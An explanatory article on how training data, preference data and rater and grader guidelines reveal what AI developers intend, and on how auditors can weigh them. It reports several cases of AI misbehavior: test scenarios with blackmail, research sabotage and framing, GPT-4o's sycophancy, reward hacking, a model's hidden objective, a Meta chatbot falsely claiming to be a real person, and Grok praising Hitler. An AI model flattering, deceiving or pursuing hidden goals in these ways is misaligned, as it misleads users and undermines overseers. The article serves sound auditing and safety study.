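# What training data and rater guidelines can tell an auditor about an AI model's intended behavior

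## The material that shapes an AI assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks in a certain manner. Many developers publish a model specification, a statement of how their models should behave. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls its specification a constitution. The training itself uses other material: example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, scores, and the developer's instructions to whoever does the judging. Outsiders rarely see any of this. An auditor who could inspect it would have evidence, independent of the developer's public statements, of what the developer wanted, and at least some basis for predicting what the model will do.

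### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers start with pre-training, in which they feed the model a huge amount of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token slightly better. The resulting model can reproduce a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Suppose someone writes, "My landlord is keeping my whole deposit over one scratch on the floor. Can he do that? Under 100 words, please." The model may well continue with another tenant's complaint instead of answering, because that is often what comes next on a web forum.

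*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) points out that pre-training text has already shaped a model's biases and assumptions by the time alignment begins. If the assistant later answers the deposit question as though every tenant lived in California, the cause may be web text that nobody chose with tenants in mind.

Post-training is everything the developer does next to turn the text predictor into an assistant with particular habits. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. A good answer to the deposit question might say that deductions normally have to match the damage, that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, and that the tenant should ask the landlord for an itemized list in writing. The algorithm works much as before, but the model now learns to predict this answer. The prompt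 and answer are kept together as an example, and a large collection of examples makes up the fine-tuning data. Examples generally don't include the reasons for what the answers say. A reader can see that the writer mentioned local rules, but can't tell whether the developer required that or the writer just happened to be careful.

The next kind of material is comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same question. Answer A is short and unqualified: "No, that's illegal. Threaten to sue." Answer B says that it depends on the country and suggests the itemized list. A rater picks B. The record contains the prompt, the two answers, a mark for the winner and sometimes a note on how clear the win was. Many such records make up the preference data. Choosing an answer is quicker than writing one, and a comparison can show that one kind of mistake is worse than another, which an example can't.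 But the rater's single mark covers every difference between the two answers. B is more accurate, longer and more polite than A, and the training algorithm has no information about which of these differences led the rater to pick it.

A developer can train the assistant directly on the comparisons with a method called direct preference optimization, which makes the winning answers more probable relative to the losing ones. Alternatively, the developer can first train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. It is trained so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater would choose. If it scores B at 1.7 and A at −0.4, it predicts that a rater would choose B, though neither score means much alone. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read.

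Reinforcement learning needs that volume. The model attempts the deposit question many times, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. People can supply the scores, mostly indirectly through the reward model. A program can score whatever can be checked mechanically, such as the result of a sum or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Here it could give zero to any answer over 100 words. An AI grader, which is another language model, can also score the attempts using written criteria called grader instructions. One criterion might be "Does the answer tell the tenant that the rules vary by place?"

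By this point the model may have tools, so a single attempt at the deposit question can include a web search, two opened pages on tenancy law, some written reasoning and a draft letter to the landlord. A training transcript records what the model did in one episode, and is preferably filed with the reward the model received. The model, not a person, produced the behavior in the transcript. The developer's wishes show up only in the choice of task and in the scoring, so bad behavior in a transcript is no sign that anybody wanted it. An auditor would need to see the reward alongside the transcript.

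Developers mix and repeat these stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), the post-training recipe published by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a fairly simple version. The model is trained first on prompts with completions, then on preferences, and then with what it calls verifiable rewards, which a program can check.

### Who writes and judges it

In one small project, Sencar and colleagues had seven domain experts, all with doctorates or working toward them, spend about a year turning a framework of Islamic ethics and jurisprudence into training data. An expert typed a question, saw answers from three models side by side, and labeled each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. If no answer was unacceptable, the team discarded the question. Otherwise an expert wrote a better answer, either from scratch, by editing a model's attempt, or by adapting an outside source. The team then paired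 the rejected answers with the new ones to make preference data. The project produced roughly 2,800 examples and 5,400 preference pairs.

The dataset is tiny by commercial standards, but it still had an effect. On 150 new questions, experts who did not know which model was which preferred the one trained on the examples in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made a smaller difference, 28.0% against 20.9%, which could be chance. Every question was included because some model got it wrong, so a topic that fills many rows is one where models did badly, not necessarily one that users ask about often or that the experts cared about most. The senior experts also kept refining the framework during the work, so the written principles are partly a product of the examples.

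In a large company, the people who decide on principles and the people who apply them tend to be further apart. Staff write the specification and the rater guidelines, which tell paid workers how to write, compare or score answers. The company then hires contractors through data firms to do much of the writing and comparing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names Turing and Mercor among the firms entering this business, along with Scale AI, in which Meta bought a stake in 2025. A contractor choosing between two answers may never have read the specification, and may know the company's policy only through the guidelines.

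AI models now do much of both jobs. In April 2022 Anthropic described training an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. By December it had introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model applies a written list of principles to do work that large-scale human feedback had done before. Human raters still matter, but post-training does not consist mainly of their work.

### How a specification gets into training

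If a model can write and judge training material, the developer can give it the specification directly instead of having people turn the specification into training material. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a research post from Anthropic, gives the most detailed public account of that role.

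One way to shape an assistant is to train it on synthetic documents. A model writes large numbers of texts that resemble ordinary pre-training material, such as discussions of what Claude is like or openly fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The developer then trains on them as if they were web pages. For the deposit question, such a text might be a short story in which an AI helps a tenant and admits to not knowing the local law. The story has no prompt, model answer or rating, so it fits none of the usual kinds of record, and someone searching the fine-tuning data for tenancy questions would miss it. Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic documents with fictional scenarios in which blackmail would serve the model's goal. Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the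 stories weren't written to target such situations. Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that teaching a model the content of its specification changes how it generalizes from later alignment training.

Developers can also generate training examples from the constitution. In one pipeline, the researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user wants advice on a hard problem. Claude then improved the prompts, drafted answers, reread each exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit. That last rewrite mattered most. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with it and 19% without it, averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

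Another of their experiments should worry an auditor more. The team built training sets from scenarios much like the tests, and kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined to do wrong. An AI judge did the filtering. Training on about 10,000 of these moved the misbehavior rate from 22% to just 15%. Then the researchers added extra instructions while the model was generating its answers, which led it to reason openly about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The best version brought the rate down to about 3%. Both sets show an assistant that declines every time, so an auditor who sorted the rows into "behaves" and "misbehaves" would have called them the same. The instructions that made the difference are not in the data at all. (These are Anthropic's own measurements on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current ones.)

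A developer can also use the specification as criteria for an AI grader in reinforcement learning or for a filter like the one above. An auditor then has to ask for more than rater guidelines, because they are only one part of the working instructions, meaning whatever the developer tells its judges, human or machine, to reward. Grader instructions are the other part, and in some training runs they may well be the larger one. The prompts that generate documents and examples belong to neither part. A company could, without lying, hand over every guideline it ever gave to a rater and still leave out much of what shaped the model.

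### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has more than 240 pages, nearly all about how the model performed in tests. Its introductory account of training data fits on one page. Anthropic writes that the model learned from public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, and then went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to bring its behavior into line with the constitution. That one sentence covers everything described above. Two more sentences cover crowd workers, who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data work platforms. Anthropic doesn't name the platforms but says they must share its belief in fair pay. These passages don't give the number of examples or comparisons, or quote any guidelines. Much later, the card describes a review that Anthropic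 carried out on its own training data.

Anthropic is not unusually secretive. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that drop reflects stricter indicators and a different set of companies, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down. The scores by topic are more useful here than the totals:

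| Company | Policy on model behavior | How it acquires data | Properties of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 17% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% | 15% |

Companies are fairly willing to describe the behavior they want but much less willing to describe the material they use to get it. IBM's row suggests that this reluctance is at least partly a choice, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what went into a model.

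Two of the indicators bear directly on raters. One covers the instructions the developer gives for its five largest sources of human-made data, and the other covers how the workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. Wan and colleagues report that Meta used to disclose its instructions for creating data but no longer does so for its Llama 4 model. The data scores are a rough guide, since they also cover pre-training text. None of the 100 indicators covers grader instructions or the contents of preference data, so even IBM's perfect score doesn't show whether an outsider could read them. Companies have also become less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

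Anyone can run and test a downloadable model because its developer has released the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. But the weights don't come with the examples and comparisons that produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

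Ai2 went much further with Tülu 3, releasing the post-training data along with the code, the recipes for mixing the data and the tests. Others have used the release, which is decent evidence that it is usable in practice. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports fine-tuning its own base model for two passes over the mix of 939,344 samples, then training it on the Tülu 3 preference data with direct preference optimization. An auditor could read the same files without asking permission. It is harder to tell from them what Ai2 itself wanted, because the mix draws on several older collections, including one of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. When a model is trained to imitate a GPT-4 answer, some of the habits it learns are presumably ones that OpenAI chose.

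## Deciding what question each record can answer

Even when a developer releases every file, as Ai2 did, an auditor still has to decide what each file is evidence of. Take an invented claim from an invented company: "The assistant does not flatter users." The company might mean that it wrote a rule against flattery into its model specification. It might mean that its raters and graders mark flattering answers down. A customer will probably take it to mean that the model itself doesn't flatter people. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so "intended behavior" runs together three questions:

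- What did the developer publish?
- What do the working instructions and data reward?
- What does the model do?

Researchers have split the problem in a similar way for years. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Analytics India Magazine attributes the same split to DeepMind, which called the three parts the wishes, the blueprint and the behavior.

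An auditor has to work with the published statement because what a developer wants can't be inspected. The working instructions are also evidence of what the developer wants, and sometimes better evidence, since a company that pays people to reward a kind of answer presumably wants it. If the two conflict, the auditor should report the conflict rather than pick one as the real intention.

### A case where the answers differed

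OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users to please them. OpenAI then released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

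An auditor who read only the rater guidelines might well have found nothing wrong, because the problem came from which signals OpenAI combined and how it weighted them, and didn't require a written instruction to flatter. Testing the model wasn't a reliable way to catch the problem either. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

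*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general problem. Developers want to train on the true objective, a score for how good an answer really is, but nobody can observe that score, so they use a proxy. The proxy fails when it ranks answers in a different order from the true objective. If a user shares a weak business plan, an honest critique should rank above "Brilliant, quit your job", but a count of thumbs-up clicks may well put them in the opposite order. Heavy training makes this worse because it pushes the model toward answers that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, so its high scores for them are less reliable.

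The published statement has limits of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The company usually aims it zero to three months ahead of current behavior, and it doesn't include every internal policy distinction. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from it:

- Training may lag behind changes to the text.
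- Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing.
- Training can't cover every situation.
- A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

An auditor might spot behavior the data teaches by accident, and perhaps situations it doesn't cover. But a right answer given for the wrong reason looks like any other right answer.

OpenAI has also measured the gap between intended and actual behavior. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 596 short conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies against the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or frequency, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, the prompts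 were mostly simple, everyday requests, and even the best model failed about one in nine. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Askell and colleagues promise to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions, for example in system cards.

### Which records bear on which question

In the table below, "direct" means that the record contains what the question is about. "Indirect" means that the auditor must also assume something else, for example that training worked as planned. The table applies to developers that keep their training records private, as most do.

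| Record | What did the developer publish? | What do the working instructions and data reward? | What does the model do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model specification | Direct | Indirect: the developer may train on it | Indirect |
| System card | Direct | Indirect | Indirect: the developer's account of its own tests |
| Rater guidelines | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Grader instructions | None | Direct | Indirect |
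| Fine-tuning data | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Preference data | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Reward model | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Training transcripts with rewards | None | Direct | Indirect: they show an unfinished model |
| The auditor's own queries to the model | None | Indirect: habits hint at rewards | Direct |

Fine-tuning data is direct evidence of what the developer rewards only in a loose sense, since nothing scores those answers. Rater guidelines are direct but incomplete evidence, because they show what the company told its raters, who may have ignored them. An auditor checking the flattery claim who finds "mark down empty praise" in the guidelines learns about one part of the training but rather little about the model.

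### Access to data or access to the model

No training record is direct evidence of what the finished model does, and researchers disagree about how much an auditor can still learn from these records.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should get much more than black-box access, the ability to query a model and read its answers. They should also see the model's internal workings and what the paper calls outside-the-box information (documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results). The paper argues that queries alone are weak evidence because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

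An auditor can use documentation and data to decide where to look. If the raters came from an unrepresentative group, the auditor has some idea which social biases to test for. If the developer has already tested one risk heavily, the auditor can spend the time on another. If a test finds a problem, the auditor may be able to trace it to a dataset or someone's decision. In the GPT-4o case, a note that OpenAI was adding thumbs-up data to the rewards would have been a fairly good reason to test for sycophancy before release.

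Casper and colleagues' examples of successful data audits show that people can find bad content by looking for it. Researchers found previously unnoticed hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. The examples are less useful here because they don't show that people can predict a model's behavior from what they find.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, think that such predictions can't be conclusive, mainly because of model multiplicity. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings. Two companies could train on identical preference data and end up with one assistant that flatters and another that doesn't. An auditor would need the trained models to tell which is which, so Cen and Alur make query access the minimum for a meaningful audit.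 They also argue that queries expose fewer trade secrets than data does, that the same test works on differently built models, and that an auditor can pose situations that haven't come up yet. They compare auditing through queries to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

The argument from multiplicity seems right, but Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of such tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, because a developer could give the auditor doctored answers. Cen's later paper with Goyal and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it learned from. The test used small classifiers, not chatbots, but a company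 that wanted to hide flattery could presumably do something similar.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur ask how to establish that a model has some property. Casper and colleagues mostly want auditors to know which properties to test for and who is responsible for a failure, and the first use they give for outside-the-box information is designing better tests. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which are relevant to blame under much of US law. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues wrote in an earlier post, *Auditing AI*, that training data and procedures do "speak to the intentions of an AI developer".

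One of Cen and Alur's own examples is a good argument for inspection. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Anyone who had seen the weights could at least have asked about them. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

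The main remaining dispute is how much access to demand beyond queries. Cen and Alur think that auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, while Casper and colleagues think that secure arrangements can make wide access safe enough. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) takes the middle view that the access an auditor needs depends on the question.

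Goyal and colleagues now have some experimental support for that view. Extra queries helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but internal access helped more in detecting lies by language models. A lie detector trained on 100 transcripts plus one layer of the model's internal activity slightly outperformed one trained on 3,000 transcripts alone. The study didn't vary access to training data, so it can't settle the argument about data. The most relevant evidence they cite is an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, a goal it had acquired in training and did not disclose, while a team limited to queries failed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors can often only query the model, and only as far as the developer allows.

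### How much a search should change the auditor's mind

Suppose the auditor of the flattery claim can search the working instructions for anything that rewards agreeing with the user. The auditor can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much the result should change their confidence in the claim. The numbers here are illustrative.

Before searching, the auditor puts the probability that the model flatters at 0.3. If the model does flatter, the chance of finding an instruction that rewards agreement is 0.5. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1, because a company can have such an instruction without the model picking up the habit. It may help to imagine 1,000 assistants in this position:

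| Result of the search | Model flatters | Model does not flatter | Share that flatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor finds an instruction | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| Auditor finds nothing | 150 | 630 | 19% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results directly:

P(flatters, given a find) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68

P(flatters, given a clean search) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.19

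The find is stronger evidence than a clean search would be, because it would be unusual if the model didn't flatter. It is five times as likely with a flattering model as with an honest one (0.5 against 0.1). A clean search is only 1.8 times as likely with an honest model as with a flattering one (0.9 against 0.5), since half of flattering models also pass. Those models may have learned to flatter from thumbs-up clicks or web text, or the instruction may be in a file that the auditor never received. For a clean search to be five times as likely with an honest model, the search would have to catch about 82% of flattering models instead of 50%.

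The weights also depend on how the auditor runs the search. If the company chooses which files to hand over, the chance of a find with a flattering model might drop to 0.2. A clean search then lowers the probability only from 0.3 to 0.28, so it is hardly worth doing. A loose definition of a find makes a find weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor counts phrases like "be warm and supportive", and these appear for 40% of the honest models. A find then raises the probability to only 0.35. It's best to write down what will count as a find before opening the files.

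Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes that the model complies and rejects that presumption only if the evidence is strong enough. Such a test can't confirm the presumption, so an auditor who finds no evidence of flattery should never conclude that the model does not flatter. They also point out that presuming compliance gives the company little reason to share evidence. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn it.

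Even if the auditor finds instructions that reward agreement, there is still roughly a one-in-three chance that the model doesn't flatter, so the auditor would need to test it. But the auditor could report before testing that the company had rewarded agreement in at least part of its working instructions.

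## Reading the guidelines given to raters and automated graders

An auditor can report that a company rewarded agreement with users only after someone has read the instructions given to raters and graders and found the rule. Most of what the public knows about these instructions comes from leaks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on what behavior to expect from AI systems. The leaks support that view fairly well on what companies wanted, but much less well on what their models did.

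### Comparing the instructions with the specification

An auditor should start by collecting every version of the instructions, because a model may have learned from ratings made under an older version. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) contains a good list of what to request. In it, US Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft, redline (a copy with the edits marked) and final version of Meta's chatbot rules, along with regional variants, appendices, and earlier and later policies. He also asked for a list of every product and model the rules governed, the guidelines for evaluators, and documents showing who changed the rules, when, why, and what then changed in the products. The list of products and models is easy to forget, but an auditor needs it to know which chatbots a rule applied to.

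The next job is to split the specification and the working instructions into single rules and match them up. For the invented company that claims its assistant does not flatter users, the results might look like this:

| Specification | Working instructions | What the auditor can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do not flatter users" | "Mark down empty praise" | The company put at least some effort into training this rule |
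| "Do not flatter users" | Nothing on flattery | The company may train the rule in some other way, or not at all |
| Nothing on how answers end | "Prefer answers that end by offering more help" | The company has a preference that it did not publish |
| "Do not flatter users" | "Prefer answers that affirm the user's plans" | The two documents conflict |

An unpublished rule doesn't necessarily contradict what a developer has published. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the public version as "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", though it may leave out some details. By that standard, OpenAI could keep a rule about closing lines private, but a private instruction to affirm users' plans would conflict with the published text, which discourages sycophancy.

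Worked examples deserve closer reading than general rules, because two companies can both tell raters to prefer respectful answers and mean different things by it. An example with a prompt, an answer, a verdict and a reason shows what the company meant in at least one case. Raters in a hurry probably also rely more on the examples than on the rules.

The auditor should also write down how the company combines the scores. Suppose raters score each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for honesty, and the company gives helpfulness 70% of the weight. A user shares a weak business plan. A flattering answer gets 9 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and a frank answer gets 6 and 9. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score, 7.5 to 6.9.

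Flattering answer: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5

Frank answer: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

The flattering answer scores higher overall even though the raters followed the company's instructions and marked it down for dishonesty. With these marks, it scores higher whenever helpfulness has more than 62.5% of the weight. An auditor who noted the honesty rule but ignored the weights would misjudge what the company rewards.

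Finally, an auditor needs to know the date of every change. A rule that a company added in June can't have shaped a model that finished training in May. Dates can also show what prompted a change, which mattered in Meta's case.

### Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

The most revealing leak so far is a Meta document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described in two stories on August 14, 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both stories. Meta's staff and contractors used the document to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, including those on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

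These are some of the lines that Meta drew:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation, including praise of an eight-year-old's body | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| Medicine | Telling someone that healing crystals are the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" |
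| Public figures | A false article claiming that a living British royal has chlamydia, with a disclaimer | The same article without a disclaimer |
| Violent images | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |

In the crystals example, Meta acknowledged that the information was obviously wrong but allowed it "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". So a chatbot could invent a cancer treatment as long as it didn't recommend one. An auditor who saw only the ban on definitive medical advice would probably have assumed that Meta was trying to protect patients from bad information.

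Horwitz also noticed that Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. One Meta chatbot, "Big sis Billie", told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. The rules did not prohibit the chatbot's behavior, but an auditor can't tell from the document whether that omission caused it. The case still gives auditors a good reason to list the subjects that neither the specification nor the instructions cover.

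The leak showed that Meta had told the people training its chatbots to accept romantic conversation with children. Outsiders already knew partly about the behavior, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, maintained that company policy prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors. Before the leak, someone who knew only about the report and the stated policy could reasonably have blamed a failure of training.

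Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages about romance with children, and Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Meta also told TechCrunch the errors were in notes and annotations on the underlying document. Stone conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages that Reuters had flagged were still in place, as Global News also noted in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, and Meta declined to share the new version. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Markey objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after Reuters exposed them.

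The claim of an error is hard to reconcile with the text, which contains a general rule, several sample answers, and a limit at age 13 that someone must have thought about. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said that the example about the eight-year-old had a prompt, an acceptable answer and an explanation. Current and former employees also told Reuters that the policies reflected the company's push for engagement. But the people who approved the 200 pages may not have read every example. The edit history that Hawley demanded could show who added the passages and who saw them.

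The dispute hardly matters for some purposes, because a contractor who followed the document would have accepted these answers whether or not senior managers knew what was in it.

The rules' effect on the chatbots is less clear. Meta's document said that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz explained to Hendrix that "acceptable" meant roughly that Meta would not adjust the model because of such an answer. The document therefore set limits on what the model could say. A rule like "prefer flirtatious answers" would push a model toward flirting, while a rule that flirting is acceptable only removes a penalty, so the model keeps whatever tendency it picked up from web text or other rewards. The leak is thus strong evidence that Meta's rules did not require trainers to correct this behavior, but weak evidence of how often it happened. The published excerpts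 also do not show which models the rules shaped or for how long.

Business Insider later obtained the revised guidelines. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, Meta explicitly barred romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, as well as advice to minors about intimate physical contact, but still allowed chatbots to discuss abuse as a topic. Comparing the two versions shows that Meta changed what it told contractors, but not whether it retrained any chatbot.

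### Instructions from data firms

Documents from data firms are harder to interpret than a developer's own. Scale AI, one of the largest data firms, kept instructions for its clients' projects in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages.

At least seven of the documents were manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. They covered particular weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. A specification usually won't list what the developer thinks its model gets wrong, because it describes good behavior. But a manual for fixing a fault is no evidence that the fault went away. Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be, and the documents for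 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described at least ten projects. A rule from any of these may apply to that project alone, so it would be a mistake to read Meta's standards for speech as a policy on how its chatbots should write.

Authenticity is also a problem, because anyone with the link could edit some of the files. An auditor would want the revision history as well as the current text.

Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, made a similar mistake when it left an 83-page internal document called "Updated Safety Guidance" public. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge told the contractors who judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe that most of the changes let chatbots do "MORE than we allowed them to do before". It added that workers who kept marking harmless answers as unsafe might be "overthinking it".

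Some distinctions were very fine. A chatbot should refuse "how do I break into an office building?" but could answer "how do people break into office buildings?" with a general explanation. It could explain how factories make guns, but not how to print one. It should not give medical advice and should tell the user to consult a professional. If a user claimed that AI was going to take over the world, the worker was to mark the conversation as unrelated to safety. Published policies are rarely this detailed, and an auditor could turn nearly every pair of examples into a test.

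Surge's guidance covers chatbots in general, so it is unclear which model it could be used to test. Surge's clients include Google and OpenAI, according to Inc., and Futurism reports that its contractors help train Anthropic's Claude. Any of these companies might have asked for the rules, or none. Surge said the document was "several years old" and only for internal research. That reply is not very convincing, because Surge had last updated the document on July 16, 2024, about a year before Inc. reported on it, and had addressed it to workers doing the labeling. Still, parts of the text may be much older than the last edit, and a year is a long time in this industry.

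Another Surge document shows that a data firm's instructions may not reflect the developer's intentions. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a spreadsheet of sources for people working on Claude. Its approved sources included Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it blacklisted the *New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic responded that Surge had made the list without Anthropic's involvement and that it had learned of the list only that day. If so, the list is no evidence that Anthropic distrusts the *New York Times*. It could still have influenced Claude, because contractors who followed it would have drawn on some sources and avoided others. An auditor should record who wrote each instruction and whether the developer approved it, and record separately whether raters used it.

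### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI leaves less doubt about who wrote its rules. The company employs people it calls tutors to train its chatbot, Grok, and new tutors have to review a document on the company's principles. In public, Musk has called for a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Business Insider's *Inside Grok’s war on woke*, from February 2025, lists the ten principles in the document, which include "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Many developers could sign up to those two.

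The examples are much more distinctive. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalized groups differently. xAI rated this "a violation of our principles", singling out the word "however" for undermining what should have been "a hard yes". In another example, Grok listed what the US government was doing about the "border crisis", and xAI marked the answer down for leaving out the government's critics. So tutors learned to penalize a qualification on one subject and a missing viewpoint on another, which nobody could have worked out from "be unbiased".

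Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily prioritize right-wing beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". An auditor with the whole document could help resolve this disagreement by counting how many corrections point in each political direction. The published examples are too few for that, and reporters may have picked the most striking ones.

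Even a clear slant in the instructions wouldn't be enough to establish how Grok behaves. The *New York Times* put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, which are close to the topics of some of the most pointed examples xAI had given tutors. Someone who predicted Grok's movement from those examples would often have got the direction wrong.

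The survey measured the combined effect of everything xAI changed, so it can't isolate the tutors' influence. Developers also give a finished chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives with every conversation, and they can rewrite it overnight without retraining the model. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, PolitiFact concluded that Grok's training, xAI's instructions on how to respond, and the material Grok aggregates had all likely played a role.

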